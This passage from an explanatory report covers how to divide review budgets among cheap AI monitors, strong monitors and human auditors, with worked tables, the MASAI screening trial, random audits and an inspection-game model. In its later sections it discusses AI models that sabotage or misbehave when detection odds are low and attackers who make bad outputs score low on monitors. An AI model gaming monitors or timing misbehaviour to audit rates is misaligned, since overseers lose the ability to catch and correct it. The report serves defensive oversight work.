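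The detection-per-dollar rule gives the same split. Suppose the strong monitor sends 7.5% of the outputs it reads to auditors. Each output it reads then costs an average of $4, with $1 for the check and $3 for audits, and a bad one has a 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% chance of being caught. Auditing an output directly costs $40 and has a 95% chance of catching a bad one.

| Place in the cheap monitor's ranking | Outputs | Chance that one is bad | Caught per $1,000 by direct audit | Caught per $1,000 by strong check first |
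|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 1 in 200 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| 1–5% | 400 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 5–10% | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| 10–20% | 1,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Bottom 80% | 8,000 | 1 in 66,667 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

In every row, putting the strong check first catches nine times as many bad outputs per dollar as a direct audit, because it catches nine tenths as many at a tenth of the cost. If the operators work down the last column, spending $4 an output, the $4,000 runs out at the end of the third row. This gives them 1,000 strong checks and 75 audits.

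The whole system spends an average of about $6,000 for each bad output it catches. The third row of the table, where this budget stops, costs about $23,000 per catch, and the fourth would cost about $58,000. An organisation that loses $30,000 from a typical bad output should therefore stop at the third row, even though the average cost per catch is well below $30,000.

Doubling the base rate would double every figure in the last two columns and leave their order unchanged, so the operators can divide a *fixed* budget without knowing the base rate if they know where bad outputs are concentrated. They do need the base rate to decide how large the budget should be.

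The auditors' 95% catch rate is optimistic, given that the radiologists in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's experiment missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare. If auditors catch only 70% of the bad outputs they review, the best split catches 50% of all bad outputs and direct auditing catches 35%. The order of the four splits stays the same as long as the auditors are equally good in each. In the three splits with a strong monitor, roughly one audited output in a hundred is bad, so the auditors' catch rate is unlikely to differ much among those three.

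The strong monitor in the table uses one threshold for its whole list, but a policy that varies the threshold with the cheap monitor's ranking can do better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to both scores together, and when the monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. An output near the top of the cheap monitor's ranking should therefore be audited at a lower strong-monitor score. Suppose the strong monitor sends 17.4% of the top 100 outputs and 2.5% of the next 1,600 to audit. This takes 1,700 strong checks and 57 audits, costs the same $4,000 and catches about 72%. The gain of three or four points over a single threshold depends heavily on the independence assumption, and a single threshold is simpler to run.

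The best list gets longer as models get cheaper. If the price of a strong check fell to 21 cents, as it would after a year at the slow end of Roodman and Bye's range, 2,000 checks would leave money for 89 audits instead of 50. The system would then catch about 70% of the errors, compared with 69% for a list of 1,000, if we draw straight lines between the known points on the strong monitor's curve.

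None of these policies has a person review the bottom 80% of the ranking, which contains 12% of the bad outputs. If the cheap monitor's figures are right, a person's time is better spent on the top 20%. Random audits would test whether those figures are right, but this calculation doesn't count that benefit.

### How many layers a cascade needs

If one intermediate monitor adds 21 points, a second might seem worth trying. The closest evidence comes from cascades that answer questions instead of reviewing work. A cheap language model answers first and reports a confidence score, and a more expensive model takes over if the score is below a threshold. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) asked how many models such a cascade should contain.

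Bouchard derives the same condition as the detection-per-dollar rule. At the best setting, the expected gain in accuracy divided by the expected extra cost is the same at every threshold. If one threshold offered more accuracy per dollar than another, moving some of the spending to it would raise accuracy at the same total cost. The condition is also useful in practice. A search that used it came within 0.12 percentage points of an exhaustive search in all 20 comparisons on new questions.

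The experiments used eight models, five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and nine ways of scoring confidence. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard chose the best models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points.

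Longer cascades often scored higher on the questions used to choose them but not on new ones, which is a sign of overfitting. But overfitting explains only part of the result, because a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget when Bouchard chose and tested on the same questions, where overfitting could not hide any benefit.

The rest of the explanation is in what the confidence scores measure. Their quality is usually summarised by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Let π₁ be the share of questions that the cheap model answers correctly and *A*₁ the AUROC of its score for its own answers. Let π₂ be the share that the costly model answers correctly and *A*₂ the AUROC of *the same score*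 for the costly model's answers. Averaged over all possible rates of escalation, a two-model cascade beats random escalation by

π₁(1 − π₁)(*A*₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(*A*₂ − ½).

The second term is subtracted because, when a score mostly reflects how hard a question is, the questions sent to the costly model will include ones it also gets wrong. Suppose a cheap model is right 70% of the time, with an *A*₁ of 0.8, and a costly one is right 85% of the time. The average gain is 3.8 points if *A*₂ is 0.7 but 2.5 points if *A*₂ is 0.8, although the score detects the cheap model's errors equally well in both cases.

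Bouchard tested this with simulated scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. The benefit disappeared at the same AUROC when the scores also reflected difficulty that the models shared. The best two-model cascades used real confidence scores with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

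The invented example has far better scores than that. Its figures imply an AUROC of at least 0.90 for the cheap monitor and 0.94 for the strong one, and its auditors handle hard cases as easily as any others. Operators whose monitors are less accurate should expect the middle layer to add less than 21 points. Bouchard's small gains don't apply directly either, since the experiments have no human stage and no rare event to find. In the example, the middle layer mainly keeps false alarms from reaching a person who costs 40 times as much. A fourth layer would have few false alarms left to remove, and Bouchard's results are a good reason to test one on fresh data before paying for it.

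Bouchard's condition also implies that a monitor should escalate the cases where an auditor is likely to reach a better verdict, rather than simply those it flags as suspicious. If it escalates every output it has trouble judging, auditors may spend their time on outputs they have trouble judging too.

To set a threshold, operators need to know how the cheap and costly reviewers compare on the same outputs. Sun, Zeighami and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Data Processing with Holistic Data Understanding*, make this comparison for sorting text records on a fixed budget. Their system runs the costly method on a sample, compares the cheap method's answers with it, and sets the confidence level above which it accepts the cheap answer. An ordinary sample would help little in review, because if 1 output in 10,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing a bad one. The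 sample needs planted errors, like those used to test the auditors.

### When auditors have different skills

So far, this section has assumed that all auditors are equally good. Real auditors have different specialities and limited hours, and giving each case to whoever is best at it can be a poor policy.

Suppose the day's queue has 50 pieces of code and 50 customer replies, all equally likely to be bad, and two auditors who can each read 50. Ana recognises 95% of bad code and 90% of bad replies. Ben recognises 90% of bad code and 60% of bad replies. Ana is better at both and best at code, but if she takes the code, the pair catch only 77.5% of the bad outputs. If she takes the replies and Ben takes the code, they catch 90%. Ana's time is most useful where her lead over Ben is largest. Mathematically, each auditor's time gets its own multiplier, which measures the value of that time, and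 a case goes to Ana only if she adds enough detection over Ben to justify using her more valuable time.

Research on this problem grew out of "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to a person who is more likely to be right. Most early methods assumed a single person, or people with unlimited time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a method would send every case to one expert if that expert outperformed the model and all the other experts.

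Their system for reviewing financial fraud alerts has three parts. A classifier estimates whether each alert is real fraud. A second model predicts how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly. An optimiser then assigns the whole batch at once to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Missed fraud and false alarms can have different costs, and managers can change the workload limits from day to day without retraining anything.

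Errors cost 8.4% less on average across the tests than under the comparison methods. The nine analysts were simulated because few datasets record several people's decisions, so the gain with real analysts could be smaller or larger. The approach is still practical for an organisation that audits AI outputs, because it needs only one past verdict per case and most audited outputs will have been read by one person.

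Bouchard cites later methods by Mei and colleagues (2025), Ding and colleagues (2025) and Markovic-Voronov and colleagues (2026) that choose which language model handles each query under similar limits on budget, delay or capacity. In the example, these methods address the use of AI monitors, which cost less than human auditors, but the human hours run out first.

### A cascade in breast screening

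The largest test of a cascade with human reviewers is a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Like an error that isn't deliberate, cancer doesn't adapt to the reviewers' policy. It is also rare in screening, and missed cases sometimes come to light later. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

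The trial's final results came out in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This was enough to show that the new method was not meaningfully worse, which was the trial's main question, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

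The method also took much less of the radiologists' time. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10 and so were assigned two readings. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group and 109,692 in the group without AI, a 44% reduction. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and called back almost the same number of healthy women, 772 and 765.

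The new allocation explains the saving but not the extra cancers detected. Under the trial's rules, no scan in the AI group was due more readings than under the standard method, and most were due fewer, so the extra detections must come from the other help the AI gave. Radiologists could see each scan's score, and for scores of 8 and above the system could also mark suspicious areas on the image. The trial's designers hoped that knowing the score would make readers more willing to call a woman back when cancer was likely and less willing when it was not, which would counter the effect of rare targets on people's judgment.

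The radiologists here showed little sign of deferring to the machine, which can also happen when auditors see its opinion. They first read each scan without the machine's marks and turned the marks on at the end. They were told to call back women whose scans were in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) found that the 1.2% of scans that the AI scored as riskiest contained 55.7% of the cancers that screening detected. This is close to the invented cheap monitor's 50% in the top 1%. Screening detected one cancer for every 14 scans with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 7 or below.

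If the number of readings were fixed, the detection-per-dollar rule would take readings away from the low-scoring scans first. Scans with scores of 1 to 7 used about two thirds of all readings in the AI group and yielded 6 of its 244 cancers. Lång and colleagues had a radiologist read every scan partly because of the legal and ethical uncertainty about letting an AI system clear a patient alone. An organisation reviewing 10,000 outputs a day at $40 an audit cannot afford to have a human check every one.

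These concentration figures are biased because they count only cancers found at screening, and operators' own records will have a similar bias. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a retrospective study, also looked at interval cancers. In that study, the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. If operators measure a monitor only on the bad outputs that reviewers have already caught, they will overrate it and assign too little review to lower-ranked outputs.

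Other studies have found smaller gains than MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI raised detection by 4%, and a Korean study in which AI support for single readers raised it by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging the three results because the studies were designed to answer different questions. MASAI used one AI system at a single centre, where mostly experienced radiologists read the scans. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

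Health economists decide how much checking to buy by setting the most they will pay for the health gained. The common British threshold is £20,000 for each additional year of life in full health (a "healthy year"), which plays the same role as the multiplier λ. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* uses a model to compare ways of combining AI with human readers. Keeping both readers and adding AI gave the largest health benefit but cost £317,423 per healthy year gained over the current programme. Replacing one reader with AI gave most of that benefit and saved £31 per woman. Keeping the second reader alongside AI costs about £104 more per woman than replacing them and adds roughly 0.00004 of a healthy year, or more than £2 million per healthy year gained.

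## How much review should be random?

In the best split so far, no human auditor reads an output from the bottom 80% of the cheap monitor's ranking. A random audit, which ignores suspicion scores, can find a bad output that the monitors missed and help measure how many they miss. How much random auditing is worth doing depends heavily on which of these the operators want.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audit programmes to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to collect it. For the estimate, it audits about 15,000 randomly sampled tax returns a year, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Its other audits go to returns that look likely to owe more.

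### Searching for someone who comes back

One argument for spreading checks widely comes from airport security. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a group of travellers that includes one attacker. The screeners have an accurate estimate *p*ᵢ of the chance that traveller *i* is the attacker. The same travellers pass through repeatedly, and the screeners keep no record of whom they have searched. Each search picks traveller *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and the screeners want to choose the *q*ᵢ so that they find the attacker as soon as possible.

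If traveller *i* is the attacker, each search succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ, so success takes 1/*q*ᵢ searches on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the attacker gives

average number of searches = Σ *p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ.

The *q*ᵢ must add up to 1, so finding the minimum requires a Lagrange multiplier, as in the budget problem. Setting the derivative for each traveller to zero gives −*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ² + λ = 0, which makes *q*ᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ. A traveller 100 times as suspect as another should therefore be searched 10 times as often.

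Searching in full proportion to suspicion means setting *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. Every term in the sum is then 1, so with *N* travellers the average is *N*. Uniform searching sets *q*ᵢ = 1/*N*, so each term is *Np*ᵢ. The *p*ᵢ add up to 1, so the average is again *N*. Screeners who search in full proportion to their accurate estimates therefore do no better on average than if they searched uniformly.

Suppose that one of 1,000 user accounts is misusing an AI model, and that ten of the accounts are each 100 times as suspect as any of the other 990. If a single check is enough to expose the bad account, the policies compare as follows:

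| Policy | Share of checks on the ten suspects | Average checks if the bad account is one of the ten | Average checks if it is not | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full proportion | 50% | 20 | 1,990 | 1,000 |
| Square root | 9% | 109 | 1,090 | 597 |
| Ranked list, no repeats | first ten checks | 5.5 | 505.5 | 254 |

Checking in full proportion finds the bad account quickly if it is one of the ten. But half the checks keep going to the same ten accounts, which doubles the wait if the bad account is elsewhere, and the two cases are about equally likely. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, derives the square-root rule for searches in general and gives a smaller example with two hiding places, one of which holds the target 99% of the time. Matching the searches to those odds takes two tries on average, while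 the square-root rule, which sends 91% of the searches to the likelier place, takes 1.2.

### Outputs that pass only once

The waste in Press's problem comes from searching the same people repeatedly. *The mathematics of profiling* (2012), a blog post, objects that a hijacker needs to get a weapon onto only one flight, so screeners should choose which tickets to search, not which people. No ticket is searched twice, so the best plan is to start with the most suspicious ones. The objection is sound, and it applies to most AI outputs, because each output appears once and software can easily record which ones an auditor has read.

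In the invented example, random audits catch far fewer bad outputs than audits of the top-ranked outputs when the monitor's scores are correct. Human auditors who review the 100 outputs ranked most suspicious by the cheap monitor catch 47.5% of bad outputs. If they instead draw 100 outputs at random, with probability proportional to the square root of the suspicion score, about 11 audits fall in the top 1% of the ranking and 49 in the bottom 80%, and they catch about 6% of bad outputs. Uniform sampling catches about 1%.

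Accounts and long-running agents come back, so an operator who keeps records could use the ranked list in the table, which needs fewer than half as many checks as the square-root rule. But one clean audit doesn't clear an account that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose a tenth of the bad account's outputs are bad and each audit reads one of them at random. The square-root rule then needs 5,970 audits on average, and the best plan with perfect records still needs about 5,040. Press finds that in other cases too, the less likely a single audit is to expose the culprit, the closer the square-root rule comes to the best possible search.

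Press also adjusts the rule for culprits who are hard to recognise. If a check on a guilty account *i* exposes it with probability *s*ᵢ, the number of checks on that account should be proportional to √(*p*ᵢ ÷ *s*ᵢ). If two accounts are equally suspect but a check is only a quarter as likely to expose one of them, that account should get twice as many checks. Operators could use this rule to choose which accounts or agents to check, then start with the highest-scoring outputs within each one.

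These results assume that the monitor's suspicion scores are accurate. They would not hold against an attacker who knows the review policy and makes bad outputs score low. They can also fail without an attacker if the monitor has a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

### Measuring what the monitors miss

Searching for events and measuring how often they happen require different samples, even when all the probabilities are known. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) proves this for random sequences. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the events of interest are exactly 100 heads or exactly 85 heads in 100 tosses. The most likely single sequence is all heads, so someone who tries sequences from most to least likely will find that one first. But the many sequences with 85 heads are together about 1,200 times as likely, so an estimate of how often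 the events happen depends almost entirely on them. The outputs at the bottom of a monitor's ranking can matter in the same way because there are 8,000 of them a day, even though each one is very unlikely to be bad.

The quantity to measure is the share of bad outputs among those the AI monitor did not flag. Lawyers who use software to search large document collections call the equivalent quantity elusion, which Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define as the share of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. If auditors read 300 unflagged outputs at random and find three bad ones, the estimated elusion is 1%. With 9,900 unflagged outputs a day, that means about 99 missed bad outputs a day. Operators can then estimate the system's recall from the numbers caught and missed.

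When bad outputs are rare, the auditors will usually find none even if some exist. If elusion is *e*, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean audits operators can say with 95% confidence that elusion is at most about 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

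| Clean random audits | Cost at $40 each | Upper bound on elusion | Missed bad outputs a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | 3% | 297 |
| 300 | $12,000 | 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | $120,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | $1.2 million | 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred clean audits would rule out a monitor that misses hundreds of bad outputs a day, but if there is only one bad output a day, even 30,000 could not confirm that the monitor catches 90% of them. The bounds also assume that auditors recognise every bad output they read. If auditors recognise only 70%, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.7*n*), and 300 clean audits show only that elusion is below 1.4%.

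Legal reviewers have sometimes used sample sizes without considering their purpose. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For 9,900 outputs a day, two points is about 200 outputs. That margin is for the worst case, in which half the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 contained no relevant documents, it would support an upper bound of about 0.13%.

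Making a rare event more common reduces the number of samples needed to estimate its rate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe model to help estimate how often a model gives harmful answers that are rare but would occur at the scale of real use. This works for a fixed set of test prompts, but it doesn't replace random audits of real work, because the prompts that lead to harmful answers may not be in the set.

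*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of sample on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm and Ash failed to offer crisis resources. An AI judge flagged 800 conversations. Clinicians read the flagged conversations that the company's separate safety classifier had not already detected, and found three failures, all involving self-harm. The clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000. Six showed signs of risk, and Ash had offered resources in all six.

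The targeted search found the failures, and the random sample gave an upper bound on how many failures the search could have missed. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.5% of conversations were failures, which still allows up to 100 in 20,000. The AI judge had flagged all six risky conversations in the random sample, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 54% to 100%.

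Stamatis and colleagues also checked conversations just below the judge's threshold, where they might expect most of the misses. They found no failures among 318, which puts an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate there. They then combined the three known failures with the judge's lowest plausible recall to estimate a total of about 5.5 failures. That estimate depends on the judge detecting failures as readily as it detects other risky conversations. None of the six cases used to measure its recall was a failure, so the random sample's looser bound is safer.

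Repeated testing can make any of these bounds too optimistic. If 1% of unflagged outputs are bad, a random audit of 300 has a 5% chance of finding none of them. Operators who run 20 such audits have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no bad outputs, and reporting only that audit would be a mistake. Lewis and colleagues prove that a common practice in document review has a similar fault. Reviewers estimate recall after each batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches their target, so they tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance. In a simple case with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall at the stopping point averages about 45%. Operators should fix the sample size in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

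### Paying for both

In the example's best split, people audit 75 outputs a day. Suppose the operators replace ten of those audits, which cost $400, with audits of ten randomly chosen outputs. The strong monitor can then send auditors only 65 outputs, and the system's catch rate falls from 68.4% to about 67%. If the random audits found no bad outputs for a month, the operators would know that elusion was below about 1%.

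The same $400 gives a much tighter bound on elusion if the strong monitor reads the random outputs first. If it passes 2.5% of them to auditors, each output costs $2 to review on average, and $400 covers 200 outputs a day. With the earlier recall figures, a bad output among them has a 76% chance of being caught. A month with no bad outputs found would then put elusion below 0.07%, a bound about 16 times as tight. But a bad output that both monitors miss would never reach an auditor, so some of the random outputs should still go straight to human auditors.

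The IRS data show how much a small random share can help. Henderson and colleagues replayed the audit records from 2006 to 2014 and let different policies choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000:

| Policy | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated unpaid tax | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
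| Weighted sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

A 10% random share cut the error by a factor of more than 2.5, and the small drop in tax found could be due to chance. The weighted policy gives every return some chance of an audit and suspicious returns a higher chance. If an audited return had a 1 in 50 chance of being picked, its result counts fifty times in the estimate, to stand in for similar returns that nobody audited. This removes the systematic error, but the third column is an average over many runs, and the spread is wide enough that any one estimate could be far off.

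Random audits are easier to justify for tax returns than for sabotage, because nearly half of the randomly chosen returns led to a change of at least $200. A random audit of AI outputs will almost always find nothing, so its value has to come from what it measures.

The square-root rule also applies when operators choose which outputs to sample for measurement. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average rating by applying a cheap rater to every item and correcting the result with an expensive rater on a sample. The best probability of sending an item to the expensive rater is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that item, capped at 100%. The algebra is close to Press's because the uncertainty depends on a sum of errors, each divided by a checking rate, but here the rule does apply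 to outputs seen only once. The spread of 100 audits that put half of them in the bottom 80% of outputs caught only 6% of bad outputs when used as a search, but if the scores are accurate probabilities, it is close to the best spread for estimating how many bad outputs there are.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, using a larger model in place of the people. Their method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required for the same precision. The saving will be smaller for rare events. If operators in the example treat every flag as a confirmed bad output, the cheap monitor's squared error is about 1%, a hundred times the natural variation in a quantity that is nearly always zero. The optimal policy is then to ignore the flags and use only the expensive reviewer. To benefit from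 the monitor, operators would first have to turn its scores into realistic probabilities.

### When the monitor changes

A measurement of the monitor goes out of date when the reviewed model or the monitor changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studies both problems for a stream of AI outputs. A cheap judge scores every output for quality and a strong judge scores a sample. Each cheap score costs $0.000195 and each strong one $0.00156, eight times as much, so the total cost as a fraction of using the strong judge on everything is

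0.125 + share of outputs that the strong judge scores.

Li tested a fall in quality that the cheap judge could not see, confined to one topic and one measure of quality. One policy checks more outputs as evidence of a fall builds up in the strong judge's scores. It needs a minimum rate of strong checks at all times, because the cheap scores would never trigger one. The minimum has to be fairly high:

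| Strong checks | Falls in quality missed | Cost fraction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2%, rising with evidence | 95% | 0.21 |
| At least 5%, rising with evidence | 82% | 0.23 |
| At least 10%, rising with evidence | 53% | 0.28 |
| Always 20% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Always 30% | 28% | 0.43 |
| Every output | 2% | 1.00 |

Each run had 1,200 outputs, and quality began to fall at the 300th, so a "miss" means no alarm came within the next 900. An operator with 10,000 outputs a day would collect evidence faster. A 10% minimum for random review would cost that operator $1,000 a day at the example's prices, a quarter of the budget left after running the cheap monitor. But Li looked for a drop in average quality, and a change in the rate of sabotage that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would take far longer to detect.

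The strong judge can also change without notice, for example when its provider updates the model. A fall in scores might then mean that the outputs got worse or that the judge became stricter. To separate the two, Li keeps a set of "anchor" outputs with human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if their scores move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed. When the alarms for output scores and anchor scores go off close together, Li attributes the fall to a change in the judge.

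With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs, this method detected a real update to the judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. The update made the judge more lenient, so it could not have triggered the alarm for falling quality. Giving the judge stricter instructions was a harder test, and the method correctly identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second. With only 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 outputs, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in most runs where the judge had changed. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary statistical test after every new score. On the first dataset, this raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

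The well-supplied version costs about 64% as much as using the strong judge on every output. That includes the anchors and strong-judge checks on 30% of the outputs. The cheaper version, at 21% of the cost of full strong-judge review, misses most drops in quality.

In Li's first dataset, a changed judge typically triggered the alarm after 75 to 100 anchor scores. At the example's prices, that many strong checks would cost at most $100, plus a one-time cost of $8,000 for people to label 200 anchors. The labels need updating when the organisation's standards change. A judge that changed on only one topic could go undetected. For rare misbehaviour, the anchors must include known bad outputs, since harmless ones cannot show whether the monitor still catches bad ones. Operators could reuse the planted cases with which they test their auditors.

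## How much review deters a system that anticipates it?

In the calculations so far, the number of bad outputs was fixed, and review could only catch them. If a system anticipates review, the risk of detection can also reduce how often it misbehaves, so checks can be worth their cost even when they find nothing. The operators then need to know how high that risk has to be and how little they can spend to reach it.

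### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to spend resources on a check. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) applies this game to a pair of AI models. A "solver", which corresponds to the reviewed model, produces a good or bad output, and an "auditor" decides whether to examine it. In the simplest version, an audit always reaches the right verdict, and neither player sees the other's choice before making its own.

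Suppose that a bad output brings the model an extra gain *g*. An output earns the reward *r*ₐ if it passes an audit or if nobody audits it, and the lower reward *r*ₘ if an audit finds it bad. With an audit rate *a*, a bad output gains *g* but loses *r*ₐ − *r*ₘ with probability *a*. Good and bad outputs are equally attractive to the model when these balance:

*a* = *g* ÷ (*r*ₐ − *r*ₘ).

At a higher audit rate the model does better by behaving well, and at a lower one it does better by misbehaving.

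The auditor's choice depends on the share of outputs that are bad, *q*. An audit costs *c*, catching a bad output is worth *v*, and auditing a good output costs an extra *f*, for instance because it delays someone's work. The auditor gains nothing on average from an audit when *qv* − (1 − *q*)*f* − *c* = 0, which gives

*q* = (*c* + *f*) ÷ (*v* + *f*).

Neither the auditor nor the model can settle on one choice. If the model always behaved, the auditor would save money by never checking. The model would then always misbehave, the auditor would respond by checking everything, and the model would go back to behaving. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is a mixed one in which both choose at random. The auditor checks and the model misbehaves, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

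The invented example has 10,000 outputs a day and $40 audits. Suppose that the budget is not a constraint, audits are perfect, each bad output caught saves the organisation $30,000, and auditing a good output costs nothing extra. If the gap between reward and penalty is 20 times the gain from a bad output, the equilibrium audit rate is 5%. The equilibrium share of bad outputs is 40 ÷ 30,000, or about 0.13%, which is about 13 a day.

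### Why a harsher penalty may not improve behaviour

The two formulas have no terms in common. The audit rate depends only on what the model can gain and lose, and the share of bad outputs depends only on what the auditor can gain and lose. This leads to some odd results:

| Change to the example | Audit rate | Bad outputs a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13 |
| Gap between reward and penalty doubles | 2.5% | 13 |
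| Gain from a bad output doubles | 10% | 13 |
| Each catch saves $60,000 | 5% | 7 |
| An audit costs $4 | 5% | 1.3 |

Doubling the gap makes misbehaviour less attractive at first, but then audits find less, so the auditor does fewer of them until misbehaviour returns to its old level. *Endogenous Detection* (Spengler, 2012) summarises the same result from a 1989 paper by George Tsebelis, in which a larger fine reduces inspections but leaves the rate of offending unchanged. Cheaper audits do improve behaviour, because they are worth continuing even when bad outputs are rare. The falling price of model checks helps here too.

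The result depends on two conditions. First, the gap must be larger than the gain. Otherwise the model would misbehave even if the auditor checked everything, and a harsher penalty could change its behavior. Second, the auditor must gain nothing from the penalty itself. Van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, work through a textbook game in which a firm pays a worker a wage *w* unless it catches the worker shirking. If effort costs the worker *g* and an inspection costs the firm *h*, the firm inspects with probability *g*/*w* and the worker shirks with probability *h*/*w*. A higher wage reduces both probabilities. Shirking falls because the firm keeps the wage of any worker it catches, which gives it more reason to inspect. An auditor receives no such income when an AI model's reward is lowered in training.

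### An experiment with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a Python program for a given problem or declined. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote one test meant to make it fail or declined. The researchers then ran reference tests to see whether the program was correct.

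The researchers assigned 1 point to a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor caught, 0.1 to a refusal, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a wrong program that went uncaught. These points described what the researchers wanted and were separate from the rewards used in training. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had recently led to high point totals.

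With the controller, the share of the solver's responses (including refusals) that contained a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on 200 problems held back from training. The share ended at 59.8% and 60.8% with two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. The controller also did better on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, where the solver gave a wrong program 57% of the time, compared with 84% under one of the fixed sets.

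Much of this improvement came from declining to attempt problems. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with fixed rewards. But it chose well which problems to decline. When forced to attempt every problem, it failed 99% of those it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems.

One of the fixed sets of rewards led the auditor to decline to test 99.7% of programs by the 46th round. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an inspection game, in which a more competent solver leaves the auditor too little reason to check. That is plausible for the training problems, but the same solver still wrote incorrect programs for about 60% of the held-out problems, so many errors remained to catch. The auditor may also have stopped testing because writing a test that exposes a bug is hard and the rewards penalized failed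 attempts.

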